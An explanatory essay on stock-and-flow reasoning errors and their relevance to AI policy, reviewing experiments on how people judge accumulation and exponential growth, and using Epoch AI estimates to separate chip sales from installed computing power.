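# Stock and flow reasoning errors in AI policy: computing power, model weights and diffusion

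## Stocks, flows and delays

Stock and flow reasoning errors are mistakes about how a quantity builds up or runs down. A stock is the amount that exists at a given moment, such as the water in a bathtub. A flow is the amount added to or removed from the stock per unit of time, such as the water entering from the tap or leaving through the drain each minute. These errors matter for AI policy because many policies change a flow, while the benefits and dangers usually depend on a stock. An export control on advanced chips, for example, limits how many a country can buy in a year, but what the country can compute this year depends on all the working chips it already has.

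The arithmetic of stocks and flows is the same for chips as for water. Research on whether people misjudge it has mostly used bathtubs, shops and carbon dioxide as examples, so applying the findings to AI is an argument by analogy.

### The accumulation rule

Inflow minus outflow is the net flow, and one rule connects it to the stock:

change in the stock per unit of time = inflow − outflow

A bathtub that takes in 10 litres a minute and loses 6 gains 4 litres every minute. If somebody turns the tap down to 8, the water still rises, only more slowly. The level holds steady when the tap runs at 6. Sterman (2009), in *Stocks and Flows*, a chapter of the textbook *Business Dynamics*, writes the rule as a differential equation,

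d(Stock)/dt = Inflow(t) − Outflow(t)

and, adding up from a starting time t₀, as an integral, with s running from t₀ to t:

Stock(t) = Stock(t₀) + ∫ [Inflow(s) − Outflow(s)] ds

A stock equals what was there at the start, plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. People often get this simple relationship wrong. In *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure* (Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues, 2017), 957 people saw a graph of shoppers entering and leaving a store, and fewer than one in five could say when the store was fullest.

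Units usually show whether a quantity is a stock or a flow. A stock is measured in litres, people or dollars, and its flows in litres per minute, people per month or dollars per year. Sterman also suggests imagining the scene frozen in a photograph. Anything one could count in it is a stock, so a satellite image can show how much water a reservoir holds but not whether the level is rising. The engineer Jay Forrester observed in *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics* (2009) that company accounts separate the two, with stocks on the balance sheet and the flows that change them on the profit and loss statement.

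Suppose a company starts the year with 1,000 chips, retires 20 a month, and buys 10 fewer each month than the month before.

| Month | Bought | Retired | Net flow | Chips at month's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 20 | +80 | 1,080 |
| February | 90 | 20 | +70 | 1,150 |
| March | 80 | 20 | +60 | 1,210 |
| April | 70 | 20 | +50 | 1,260 |
| May | 60 | 20 | +40 | 1,300 |
| June | 50 | 20 | +30 | 1,330 |
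| July | 40 | 20 | +20 | 1,350 |
| August | 30 | 20 | +10 | 1,360 |
| September | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1,360 |
| October | 10 | 20 | −10 | 1,350 |

Purchases fall every month, but the stock keeps rising through August because the company is still buying more chips than it retires. By August it has cut its monthly purchases by 70 percent and owns 36 percent more chips than at the start of the year. The stock stops growing in September, when purchases equal retirements. National debt works the same way, as Sterman noted in *All models are wrong* (2002). A government that shrinks its deficit every year still adds to its debt until the deficit is gone.

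Sterman's textbook uses the HIV epidemic to show how outflows matter. The United Nations estimated that 33.4 million people had HIV or AIDS in December 1998, with 5.8 million new infections and 2.5 million deaths a year, a net flow of 3.3 million. If prevention campaigns had halved new infections to 2.9 million, the number of people with the virus would still have risen by 400,000 a year. Drugs that prevented deaths would have made it rise faster. In *Thinking in Systems*, an introduction to the subject, Donella Meadows suggests that people notice inflows more readily than outflows, and so overlook that reducing the outflow can raise a stock just as increasing the inflow can.

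Stopping an inflow does not empty the stock. The United States banned lead paint in 1978, but decades later Sterman wrote that the amount in inner-city housing was still high. The paint leaves a house only when someone strips it, at great expense, or demolishes the building.

### When a fixed share leaves each year

The company in the table retired 20 chips a month no matter how many it owned. More often, the outflow depends on the size of the stock, since a fleet twice as large will have roughly twice as many breakdowns. In the simplest case, called a proportional outflow, the same share of the stock leaves every year. In *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* (2015), a chapter of Meadows's book, oil-drilling equipment lasts 20 years on average, so 5 percent of it goes out of service each year.

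A stock with a steady inflow and a proportional outflow heads for a definite level. Say a firm buys 100 machines a year and loses 5 percent. With 1,000 machines it loses 50 and so gains 50 overall; with 2,000 it loses 100 and growth stops. If it somehow started with 3,000, it would lose 150 a year and shrink back towards 2,000. The general formula is

settling level = inflow ÷ share lost per year = inflow × average lifetime

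Little's law is the version that includes the lifetime. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) defines it for a stock in equilibrium, where inflow equals outflow.

A stock can take a long time to reach its settling level. If the firm with 2,000 machines halves its purchases to 50 a year, its settling level falls to 1,000, but it still has 1,950 machines after one year and about 1,600 after ten. These figures assume that a new machine is as likely to fail as an old one. If every machine instead lasted exactly 20 years, the machines bought before the cut would keep retiring at 100 a year, so the fleet would shrink by 50 a year and reach 1,000 in year 20. Both assumptions give the same fleet size after one year and the same final level, but under the first the firm would still have about 1,360 machines in year 20.

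Simplifying the share to a constant can also mislead. Sterman criticised DICE, William Nordhaus's influential early model of climate and the economy, for assuming that oceans and plants remove a fixed 1/120 of the excess carbon dioxide each year. In carbon cycle models, the share falls as those sinks fill up, leaving more carbon in the air than a constant share would.

### Why steady growth hides the difference

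A feedback loop exists when the size of a stock affects the flows that fill or drain it. The loop is reinforcing if it amplifies a change, as interest does with savings, and balancing if it counteracts the change, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

Savings at a fixed interest rate grow exponentially, meaning by the same percentage every year. *Thinking in Systems* estimates the doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage, so money at 7 percent doubles in ten years. An account of $100 earns $7 in its first year. Ten years later it holds about $200 and earns about $14 a year. Because the stock and the flow have both doubled, anyone who confused the two would still have made the right forecast.

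The inflow need not come from a reinforcing loop for this to happen. Any inflow that has grown at a steady rate for long enough brings the stock along at that same rate, because the contribution of whatever was there at the beginning becomes negligible. The relation is then

stock at the start of the year = inflow during the year ÷ (growth rate + share lost per year)

and since the divisor is constant, the stock and the inflow rise in step. (With a growth rate of zero, the formula gives the settling level again.) The correlation heuristic, the mistaken assumption that a stock follows the same pattern over time as its flows, does no harm here. People who live through years of steady exponential growth therefore get no warning that their reasoning is faulty.

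When the growth rate of additions changes, the stock's growth rate takes time to catch up. Suppose a stock of 100 has no losses and receives additions of 100, 200 and 400 in successive years. It grows to 200, 400 and 800, doubling each year as the additions do. If additions then stay at 400 a year, their growth drops from 100 percent to zero, but the stock still grows by half in the first year, to 1,200, and by a third in the second, to 1,600. Even if additions then fall to 200, the stock rises to 1,800. The same lag occurs when additions start growing faster, so a forecast that applies their growth rate to the stock will be too high.

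World population shows the same separation over a longer period. In 2007 there were about 21 births and 9 deaths per 1,000 people. In one scenario in *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo*, the birth rate declines steadily until it matches the death rate in 2035. The population keeps growing until then and levels off afterward.

At a given loss rate, the faster a stock is growing, the smaller it is relative to its annual inflow. By the formula above, a stock that loses 5 percent a year equals 20 years of inflow if it has stopped growing, but only two if it is growing by 45 percent a year. Because a fast-growing stock consists mostly of recent additions, an interruption in supply soon leaves it far below where it would otherwise have been, even though it shrinks no faster than the stock that had stopped growing. The policy question determines whether to compare the stock with its level a year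 earlier or with the level it would have reached without the interruption.

### Delays, and where system dynamics came from

A delay is the time between an action or event and its effect on a stock, or between a change in a stock and somebody noticing it. *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* uses a car dealer who wants enough cars on the lot for ten days of sales to distinguish three kinds of delay. The factory takes five days to fill an order, which is a delay in delivery. The dealer averages sales over five days before she believes demand has changed, which is a delay in noticing. Once convinced, she orders only a third of the missing cars at a time, which is a delay in responding.

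Demand then rises by 10 percent and stays there. In the simulation, the number of cars on the lot falls while the dealer makes sure the change is real, and falls further while her orders are on the way. When the orders arrive, she has too many cars. She cuts back too far and runs short again, and a series of swings follows. Averaging sales over two days instead of five barely changes the swings, but making up shortfalls over two days instead of three makes them much larger. Making up shortfalls over six days makes the swings smaller. The dealer's mistake was to keep ordering cars to cover a shortage that her earlier orders were already going to cover.

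Those cars are a stock too. Sterman points out that every delay contains a stock of whatever has gone in and not yet come out, such as letters in the post or office buildings under construction. This includes delays in noticing, because a manager's belief about sales is a stock that stays the same until new information changes it. In AI policy, each delay needs its own remedy. Chips that a buyer has ordered may take months to start running in a data centre. A company may not discover for some time that someone has stolen its model, and a government that learns of the theft may need longer still to act. Better monitoring shortens the time to discovery but not the time it takes to pass a regulation.

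System dynamics, a method of simulating stocks, flows, feedback loops and delays with equations, began with swings like the car dealer's. Forrester founded the field at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drawing on earlier work there on automatic control and digital computing, according to Lane and Sterman's *Jay Wright Forrester* (2011). In the mid-1950s, according to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell in a three-year cycle. The general business cycle did not account for it. Forrester worked through the company's hiring and layoff decisions by hand and showed that the firm's own structure produced the instability. Graduate students at MIT soon helped him move such calculations to computers, and he published the field's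 first book, *Industrial Dynamics*, in 1961.

Forrester argued for simulation because people often know the parts of a system well, such as who orders what and on what information, but cannot work out in their heads how the parts will behave together. Even a model with five linked stocks is too complex for that. But the computer only derives what the assumptions imply, and the assumptions can be bad. Forrester's later model of cities, in which building low-income housing contributes to stagnation, was very controversial and still is, according to the System Dynamics Society itself.

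### Four stocks in AI policy

Installed compute is the total computing power of the AI chips in use on a given date. New chips add to it once they are running, and breakdowns and retirements reduce it. For a single country, the inflow also includes imports, whether legal or smuggled, and the outflow includes chips sold abroad. An export control therefore acts on imports, which are only one part of the target country's inflow.

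Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. The stock here is the number of copies. It grows when people download open weights, which a developer has published for anyone to take, or when someone steals weights that the developer meant to keep private. It shrinks only when holders delete their copies. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so one surviving copy is enough to replace all the deleted ones easily.

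Diffusion is growth in the number of actors with a given capability, such as finding security flaws in software automatically. This stock is different from the number of copies of a model, since a copy is of little use to someone without the chips or skill to run it. Actors join the stock when access gets cheaper, when a developer releases a model or when they learn how to use one. They leave it if a provider closes their accounts, if they lose their chips or if their group breaks up.

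Safety knowledge means the accumulated methods, tests and trained people that lower the risk from AI systems. Research and training build it up. It shrinks when experienced people leave the field and when tests that worked on one generation of models stop working on the next, so it could stay level or fall even with a steady research budget. There is no agreed unit for measuring it, so claims about its net flow depend more on judgement than claims about chips do.

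## What experiments show about how people judge accumulation

Early laboratory studies of how people control changing systems used systems with many interacting parts and delayed feedback, and researchers often blamed the poor results on information overload. In 2000 Booth Sweeney and Sterman tested a much simpler system. They gave graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and draining out, then asked them to sketch how the amount of water changed. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) report in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?* that fewer than half got it right. They use the term stock-flow failure for many people's inability to infer how a stock behaves from its flows, and they ran a series of experiments to find its cause.

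### The department store task

Their main tool was a puzzle about a department store. Participants see how many people enter and leave each minute, and then answer four questions. When did the most people enter? When did the most leave? When were the most people in the store, and when were the fewest? The first two questions check whether somebody can read the data, while the other two require an understanding of accumulation. One version covers 12 minutes:

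| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |

The most people entered in minute 4, and the most left in minute 11. Finding when the store was fullest doesn't require knowing how many people it held at the start. More people entered than left in each of the first six minutes, so the number inside rose. Equal numbers entered and left in minute 7, and more people left than entered from minute 8 onward. The store was therefore fullest in minute 7, with 12 more people than at the start. (It held the same number at the end of minute 6, and the researchers accepted any answer within a minute of the correct one.) It lost 24 people over the last five minutes, so it was emptiest in minute 12, with 12 fewer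 than at the start.

The two tempting wrong answers are minute 2, when arrivals exceed departures by the most (five), and minute 9, when departures exceed arrivals by nine. The store fills fastest in minute 2 but keeps filling for another four minutes.

Cronin and colleagues first gave a version of the task covering 30 minutes, drawn as a line graph, to 173 students at the start of a graduate course on systems thinking at MIT. All had taken calculus, and 71 percent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The lines for arrivals and departures cross at minute 13, when the store is fullest. The store is emptiest at minute 30, because the area between the lines is twice as large after the crossing as before it.

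| Question | Correct answer | Answered correctly | Chose the minute with the widest margin | Said it could not be determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most entering | Minute 4 | 96% | 2% | 0% |
| Most leaving | Minute 21 | 95% | 3% | 0% |
| Most in the store | Minute 13 | 44% | 29% | 17% |
| Fewest in the store | Minute 30 | 31% | 29% | 25% |

The researchers asked 12 members of the business school's support staff which area was larger, and all 12 answered correctly, so comparing the two areas is not what makes the last question hard.

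### Ruling out simpler explanations

The graph may have held too many numbers, or people may simply be bad at reading graphs, as Ossimitz had suggested in 2002. To test both explanations, Cronin and colleagues gave the 12-minute version to 271 students in a later year of the same course and randomly assigned each to a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a written description. With the line graph, 52 percent found the fullest minute, not reliably more than the 44 percent who had found it with 30 minutes of data. The table (54 percent) and the written description (47 percent) did not help either, and students who got them made more mistakes on the two easy questions. Students did best with the bar graph, at 69 percent. With only about 64 people in each group, its lead over the line graph could be chance (p = 0.07) or a real benefit that a larger study would confirm.

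To test whether people understand accumulation but do not recognise it in a shop, the researchers gave 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University the 30-minute graph with one of three stories: shoppers in a store, water in a bathtub, or two cars travelling in the same direction, where the stock is the distance between them. Overall, 28 percent found the maximum, and the more familiar stories made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence because each group had only 13 to 18 people, too few to show whether the gap between the cars group (38 percent correct) and the store group (22 percent) is real.

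To motivate 32 undergraduates at George Mason University, the researchers told them they could leave as soon as all four of their answers were correct, but would otherwise have to stay for an hour. On the first try, 16 percent found the fullest minute, compared with 19 percent of a group without this incentive. Many did not believe it when told they were wrong. Of those who had missed the fullest minute, only 15 percent got it on the second try. By the sixth attempt, 81 percent had the answer, though some may have been eliminating minutes one at a time by then. The rest were still wrong when the hour ran out.

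In the simplest experiment, another 37 George Mason undergraduates were asked how many people were in a store at each point over five minutes. The store began empty, and each minute ten people entered and five left. The correct answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, but 18 of the 37 got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which is the net flow. On a second five-minute graph, none of the 18 could say when the store was fullest, compared with 53 percent of the students who had added up correctly. So about half of the group did not know how to accumulate a flow even when told to, and many of the others did not think to do it unprompted.

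### The correlation heuristic

People who fail the store task often make the same mistake. When asked in which minute the store was fullest, about half of those in the first MIT group who answered wrongly chose minute 8, when it was filling fastest. Cronin and colleagues attribute this to the correlation heuristic, which here means assuming that the number of people in the store must peak when the net flow does.

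Some later descriptions of this mistake are slightly inaccurate. *Judgments Based on Stocks and Flows*, by Spiller, Reinholtz and Maglio, gives minute 4, when the most people entered, as the prominent wrong answer. *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?*, by Choudhary, Rao and Dutt (2023), says that people disregard outflows. But only six of the 173 MIT students chose minute 4, while 50 chose minute 8. Most of those who answered wrongly had taken departures into account, so a reminder about the outflow would not have helped them. They needed to see that the store keeps filling as long as more people are entering than leaving, however small the difference.

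Picking a minute does not show what people think happens in between, so in the last experiment 282 MIT students were asked to draw the number of people in the store over half an hour. Each student saw one of eight pairs of flows. Overall, 54 percent drew the right shape, but the share ranged from 83 percent when both flows were constant to 19 percent for the hardest pattern. About a third of all the students, and 71 percent of those who drew the wrong shape, exactly copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

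Some of these mistakes are worse than others. In one pattern, departures stay constant while arrivals climb steadily above them, so the number of people inside curves upward. More than half of the students who saw it were wrong, but nearly all of those students drew a straight rising line, which has the right direction and misses only the acceleration. In another pattern, arrivals increase but remain below departures until the end, so the number inside falls. About 18 percent of the students who saw this pattern got the direction wrong, drawing the number rising along with arrivals.

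The pattern students found hardest is also the most relevant to policy. Arrivals at the store rise and then level off well above departures, so the number of people inside keeps growing at a steady rate. Roughly seven in ten students instead drew that number levelling off when arrivals did.

People keep using the heuristic partly because it often works. Someone who notices that illness follows eating a certain mushroom is right to reason from correlation. The heuristic also works during steady exponential growth. Cronin and colleagues suggest that schools may strengthen the habit by giving children so many problems about proportions, but they offer this as a question for research and did not test it.

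### Carbon dioxide and the case for waiting

In 2007, Sterman and Booth Sweeney tested how people judge accumulation in climate change. *A Bayesian latent mixture model approach to assessing performance in stock-flow reasoning* (Kary, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) describes their task and uses a version of it. Participants see a graph in which the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rises and then levels off in 2100, and they have to draw the path of emissions that would produce it.

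In Kary and colleagues' version, emissions start at 90 on the graph's scale, and oceans and plants remove 40. Carbon dioxide levels off only when emissions equal removal, so the emissions line has to fall to 40. The typical wrong answer is a line that rises with the concentration to about 160. The atmosphere would then be gaining 120 per period instead of the 50 it gained at the start, so the concentration would be rising more than twice as fast in the year when it is supposed to level off.

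Summaries of the 2007 results differ on how many people made this mistake. Cronin and colleagues say the vast majority of adults did, whereas Kary and colleagues say at least half of the responses followed the correlation heuristic.

Sterman argued in 2008 that the error encourages people to wait and see. Somebody who thinks that concentrations follow emissions will expect the concentration to stop rising as soon as emissions do, and to fall when they fall. Waiting until the damage is obvious then seems safe, because the problem could be stopped at any time. The argument is plausible, but the drawing task tests only whether people make the error. People can also favour waiting because of their politics or because they think action would cost too much, and their sketches of emissions don't show which reason they have.

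### How the question affects the answer

Researchers had usually sorted such drawings by eye. Kary and colleagues objected that researchers must then decide how closely a sketch has to follow the stock to count as the correlation heuristic, and can change that standard after seeing the data. Averaging the drawings is no better, since the average of a rising line and a falling line resembles neither. They instead used a latent mixture model, which treats each person as a member of one of several hidden groups and uses the person's answers to estimate the probability of each group. The groups drew emissions rising, falling, staying flat, or rising and then dropping abruptly. For all but a few of the 202 psychology students in the sample, the model assigned one group a probability above 90 percent.

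Of these students, 101 did the climate task. The share who drew a rising line exceeded the share who drew a falling one by 40 to 69 percentage points (a 95 percent interval). Another 50 saw the same graphs with emissions relabelled as spending, removal as earnings and atmospheric carbon dioxide as total debt. In this group, neither answer was clearly more common. The remaining 51 did the climate task with the debt labels added in brackets as an analogy, and their results fell in between. The data were about 4,000 times more likely if the climate and debt versions produced different answers than if they did not. For the climate task with and without the analogy, the ratio was about 14.

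The same problem can therefore produce very different answers when the subject changes, but the students did not necessarily understand debt better. Some may have followed a rule such as "debt is bad, so reduce spending", which gives a falling line without thinking about accumulation. The researchers also counted any falling line as a success, even one that ended far from the level of earnings. They pooled six studies from two years, so they had not assigned most of the students to the versions at random. In a later experiment, an overlapping team asked only for the final value instead of the whole line, and the analogy gave no benefit.

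The format of the data also affects which mistakes people make. In the 12-minute store task, among students who misidentified the minute when the store was fullest, 44 percent of those given the line graph chose the minute with the highest net inflow. Only 3 percent of those given the table did, since a table has no visible peak in the net flow. Students given the table still scored no higher, because they made other mistakes. More than half of their wrong answers were that the fullest minute could not be determined.

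That answer is harder to interpret than the others because the task does not give the number of people in the store at the start. Some participants who chose it may have understood accumulation well enough but thought the question required an actual head count. Others may have had no idea how to proceed. Both groups count as failures in the published scores.

Cronin and colleagues call stock-flow failure a fundamental reasoning error. Their experiments partly support this description, because the failure persists even when people can read the data, have few numbers to deal with and have a reason to try. But performance varies widely. The share who found the fullest minute ranged from 8 percent of one group of George Mason undergraduates to 69 percent of the MIT students with bar graphs, and the debt results suggest that the topic matters too. The evidence fits a habit that many people fall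 back on when nothing prompts them to do better, and that teaching might change.

### What improves performance

The clearest test of whether teaching helps comes from the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi, where 90 students applied for a course on modelling social systems. A computer admitted 45 of them at random, and Choudhary and colleagues compared them with the rest. All the applicants were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics at a selective institution, yet before the course about 18 percent of those admitted and 20 percent of the others could say when the store was fullest. The course took 42 hours over five months and included lectures, assignments and practice with simulation software.

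Both groups then drew the number of people in a store for eight pairs of flows. The students on the course got 64 percent right, and the others got 27 percent. Between the four problems set halfway through the course and the four set at the end, the course students' average rose from 48 to 80 percent, while the others' fell from 31 to 24 percent.

The random admission makes this good evidence that the course worked. It does not show how long the benefit lasts, because the final test came at the end of the course. The rejected students also had less reason to try hard, which may have widened the gap. On the three hardest problems, most of the trained students who were still wrong copied the shape of the flow, as the untrained ones did. Choudhary and colleagues describe an earlier course for management students that also raised scores. They report that Chinese students with strong mathematics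 have outperformed Western ones, but the low starting scores at Mandi suggest that mathematical training alone is not enough.

Much shorter interventions can help with a particular problem. In *Experience in a Climate Microworld* (2018), some participants played two rounds of a climate simulator before attempting the carbon dioxide drawing task, while others played Tetris. The simulator group relied less on the correlation heuristic. Choudhary and colleagues doubt that such practice teaches the general principle, so someone who has learned to apply it to carbon dioxide might still get the store problem wrong.

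*Understanding patterns of accumulation* (2024) reports that people made better decisions about accumulating quantities when they first had to forecast where the quantity was heading. Practice at reading values off the graph gave no clear advantage, which is consistent with the store task, where nearly everyone reads the values correctly but most still miss what they imply.

Another approach is to show people the stock itself, so that they do not have to infer it. Spiller and colleagues tested how this affects people's opinions, using American employment figures for 2007 to 2013. Some participants saw the number of private-sector jobs each month, and others saw the monthly gain or loss. During 2009, Barack Obama's first year as president, the economy was still losing jobs, but more and more slowly, so the first group saw the number of jobs falling while the second saw the losses shrinking.

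In the first experiment, with 100 people recruited online, 60 percent of those who saw a chart of the number of jobs thought Obama had made the economy worse that year, while 66 percent of those who saw a chart of the monthly changes thought he had made it better. A second experiment with 200 people had similar results, and the choice of chart shifted opinions of Obama by more than the difference between self-described conservatives and liberals. In a third experiment, half of the 401 participants answered questions about 2009 and the other half about 2010, when the economy was adding jobs at a steady pace.

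| How the economy changed | Saw number of jobs | Saw monthly change |
|---|---|---|
| 2009: improved | 8% | 77% |
| 2009: worsened | 84% | 17% |
| 2010: improved | 80% | 58% |
| 2010: worsened | 14% | 2% |

People judged by the line they were shown, so neither chart always made employment look better. The steady gains of 2010 seemed less impressive as a flat line of monthly changes than as a rising line of total jobs. Forecasts from data ending in January 2009 also differed. People who saw the monthly changes predicted losses averaging 918,000 jobs a month over the following year, while the predictions of those who saw totals implied average losses of 296,000 a month.

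The results from Spiller and colleagues show that whoever picks the chart can influence how people judge the economy. They don't prove that charts of stocks correct stock-flow failure, because the researchers don't claim that either format is more accurate, and "did the economy improve?" has no single right answer when a decline is slowing. If a decision depends on the size of a stock, it makes sense to show the stock, and to show the flow beside it if the decision also depends on where the stock is heading.

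The first experiment also gives a hint about how to draw flows. Among people who saw only the monthly changes, 82 percent placed the start of job growth within the correct nine-month window, close to the 90 percent among those who saw the totals. The chart of monthly changes had a single set of bars that crossed from below zero to above it, so nobody had to subtract one line from another. The question may also have been easier, because it asked when the number started to increase, not when it was highest or lowest. A direct comparison with the store task would have to separate the effect of the chart from the effect of the question.

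### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to see exponential growth as closer to linear than it is, and so to underestimate how large a quantity will become. It is a different mistake from stock and flow errors, although the two often appear together in discussions of AI. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (2022) traces the research back to the 1970s and notes that the bias occurs even among people with advanced training in mathematics.

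Exponential growth bias is an error in projecting one quantity over time, while stock-flow failure is an error in working out one quantity from others. Someone could know that a sum growing by 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years and still choose minute 8 in the store task. The two errors also appear under nearly opposite conditions. When everything grows exponentially, exponential growth bias causes the largest errors, but the correlation heuristic gives the right answer. The heuristic starts to fail when growth slows or reverses.

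*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) tested people's judgment against real data from the pandemic. Participants estimated the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their averaged estimates formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Overall, they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent.

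The size of the bias depends on how one describes the growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), one group learned that cases of a disease were growing by 26 percent a day, and another that they were doubling every three days, which is almost the same rate. The correct answer for both groups was close to a million cases, but the median guess was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. In the group given the doubling time, 67 percent of people underestimated, compared with 90 percent in the group given the daily rate.

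Nathan Meikle's doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), applied the idea to AI. He expected people to underestimate what AI could already do and how fast it would improve, and to resist unwelcome conclusions about it. He recruited American participants online for all six studies.

In the first study, 213 people estimated in September 2017 when computers would be able to do various things, some of which computers had already done. A computer had beaten professional poker players that year, but the median answer was 2020, and 7 percent of participants said that it would never happen. For identifying types of cancer in patients, which Meikle dates to 2016, the median was 2030 and 15 percent said never. Most participants dated these achievements too late. That might be because they underestimate exponential growth, or because they had not heard about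 the achievements.

In the second study, 388 people predicted future AI progress, and Meikle compared their answers with earlier surveys of AI experts. Participants gave earlier dates than the experts, although he had expected the public to predict slower progress. The median participant gave a 50 percent chance of machines that can do most human jobs by 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, in which it has to convince a questioner that it may be human, the participants' date was 2030 and the experts' was 2040. The expert surveys were several years older, so the comparison is imprecise, but it doesn't support Meikle's expectation.

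The third study measured exponential growth bias directly, with money. Each of 455 people imagined a bank account that started with one dollar and grew by a fixed percentage every year, and guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years without calculating. At 10 percent interest, 61 percent guessed too low for year 20 and 79 percent for year 40. At 50 percent interest, 98 percent guessed too low for year 20 and 100 percent for year 40. A dollar that doubles every year becomes $1,048,576 after 20 years, and half of the people asked that question were wrong by $1.03 million or more.

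The other three studies concerned unwelcome conclusions. In one, 802 people chose how intelligent computers are now and how fast they improve each year, then saw what those choices implied for 50 years later. Half compared computers with humans and half with chimpanzees. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 4.29 when computers were overtaking humans and 4.54 when they were overtaking chimpanzees. The gap was larger among people who had chosen fast growth, with averages of 4.31 and 4.89. In another study, 639 people rated predictions about AI that came with a happy consequence, an unhappy one or none. Agreement was about half a point lower for the unhappy versions. The last study, with 909 people, again found less agreement with unhappy outcomes and with faster growth. Meikle had predicted that the two effects would reinforce each other, but found no significant evidence that they did.

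These effects are real but modest, and no study in the dissertation tested whether the people with the strongest exponential growth bias were also the ones who underestimated AI. *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, a 2024 University of Kansas news release about a later paper by Meikle and Bryan Bonner, states the causal link more firmly than the dissertation's results support. The release also gets an exponential calculation wrong. It gives the value of a penny doubled 64 times as more than 184 billion dollars, but the correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

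### Carrying the results over to AI policy

Meikle's participants answered questions about AI but did not have to work out a stock from its flows. The stock-flow experiments tested that skill with problems unrelated to AI, and none of these studies tested policy officials. The analogy with decisions about chips or model weights is better for some purposes than for others.

The experiments most strongly support the warning that technical education doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. Students at MIT and at an Indian Institute of Technology made them on problems that need no calculation, so engineers and economists in government may make them too. The results for the hardest drawing pattern suggest that if a briefing shows chip sales levelling off, many readers will mistakenly expect the total number of installed chips to level off as well. Researchers could check this cheaply by giving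 officials the store task with chips in place of shoppers.

The percentages vary too much between groups of students to serve as an estimate for anyone else, and officials work under different conditions. Officials have more than ten minutes, can use a spreadsheet, and may have colleagues who notice a mistake. But their task is harder in other ways, because the students had exact figures for everything that entered and left, while nobody has exact figures for smuggled chips or for how quickly data centres retire old ones.

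Support for a bad policy is also poor evidence that someone has misjudged a stock. A minister who wants to wait before restricting chip sales may believe that the installed total will stop growing by itself, or may understand that it will keep growing but think the restriction would do more harm than good. Only the first reason involves the mistake that these experiments measure, and a better chart would not change the mind of a minister who had the second.

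## Installed computing power and yearly chip sales

Policymakers could test the belief that the installed total of AI chips will stop growing by itself by comparing that total with what buyers add each year. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes estimates of both. But people call both "compute", and use the same word for at least three other quantities.

### Five quantities called compute

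| Quantity | What it measures | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold per quarter | A flow | About 4 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 |
| Cumulative chips sold | A stock with nothing subtracted | About 20 million at the end of 2025 |
| Chips delivered but not yet running | A stock waiting inside a delay | 4 to 8 million at the end of 2025 |
| Installed compute | The stock in working use | 12 to 16 million at the end of 2025 |
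| Operations in one training run | An amount of work done | About 5×10²⁶ for Grok 4 |

Epoch AI estimates quarterly sales of AI chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The true figure for a given chip and quarter could easily be higher or lower by a factor of 1.5.

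Computing power can grow faster than the number of chips sold. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster. That is more than the total Epoch AI recorded for all Nvidia and Google chips in 2022 and 2023 together, about 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

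Cumulative sales are all sales since 2022, when Epoch AI's count begins. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at 20 million at the end of 2025. Its earlier announcement, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, gave more than 15 million, but the data available that January covered Nvidia's sales only to late October.

Not all of those 20 million H100-equivalents were running. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install, though by late 2025 it said installation took weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale when a server manufacturer buys the chips, before any cloud company receives them. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if the total delay between recorded sale and operation was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. So even if sales had stopped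 at the end of 2025, installed compute would still have grown by 25 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second as the remaining chips came online.

Installed compute is the hardest of the chip totals to count. Epoch AI finds individual sites from satellite images and building permits, and in September 2026 the 86 sites in its *AI data centers* held an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. For the rest, researchers have to infer what is running from chip sales and an assumed delay between sale and operation. That assumption affects other estimates, such as OpenAI's share of running compute. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which was 8.5 percent of all compute sold and either 11 or 14 percent of what was running, depending on the assumed delay.

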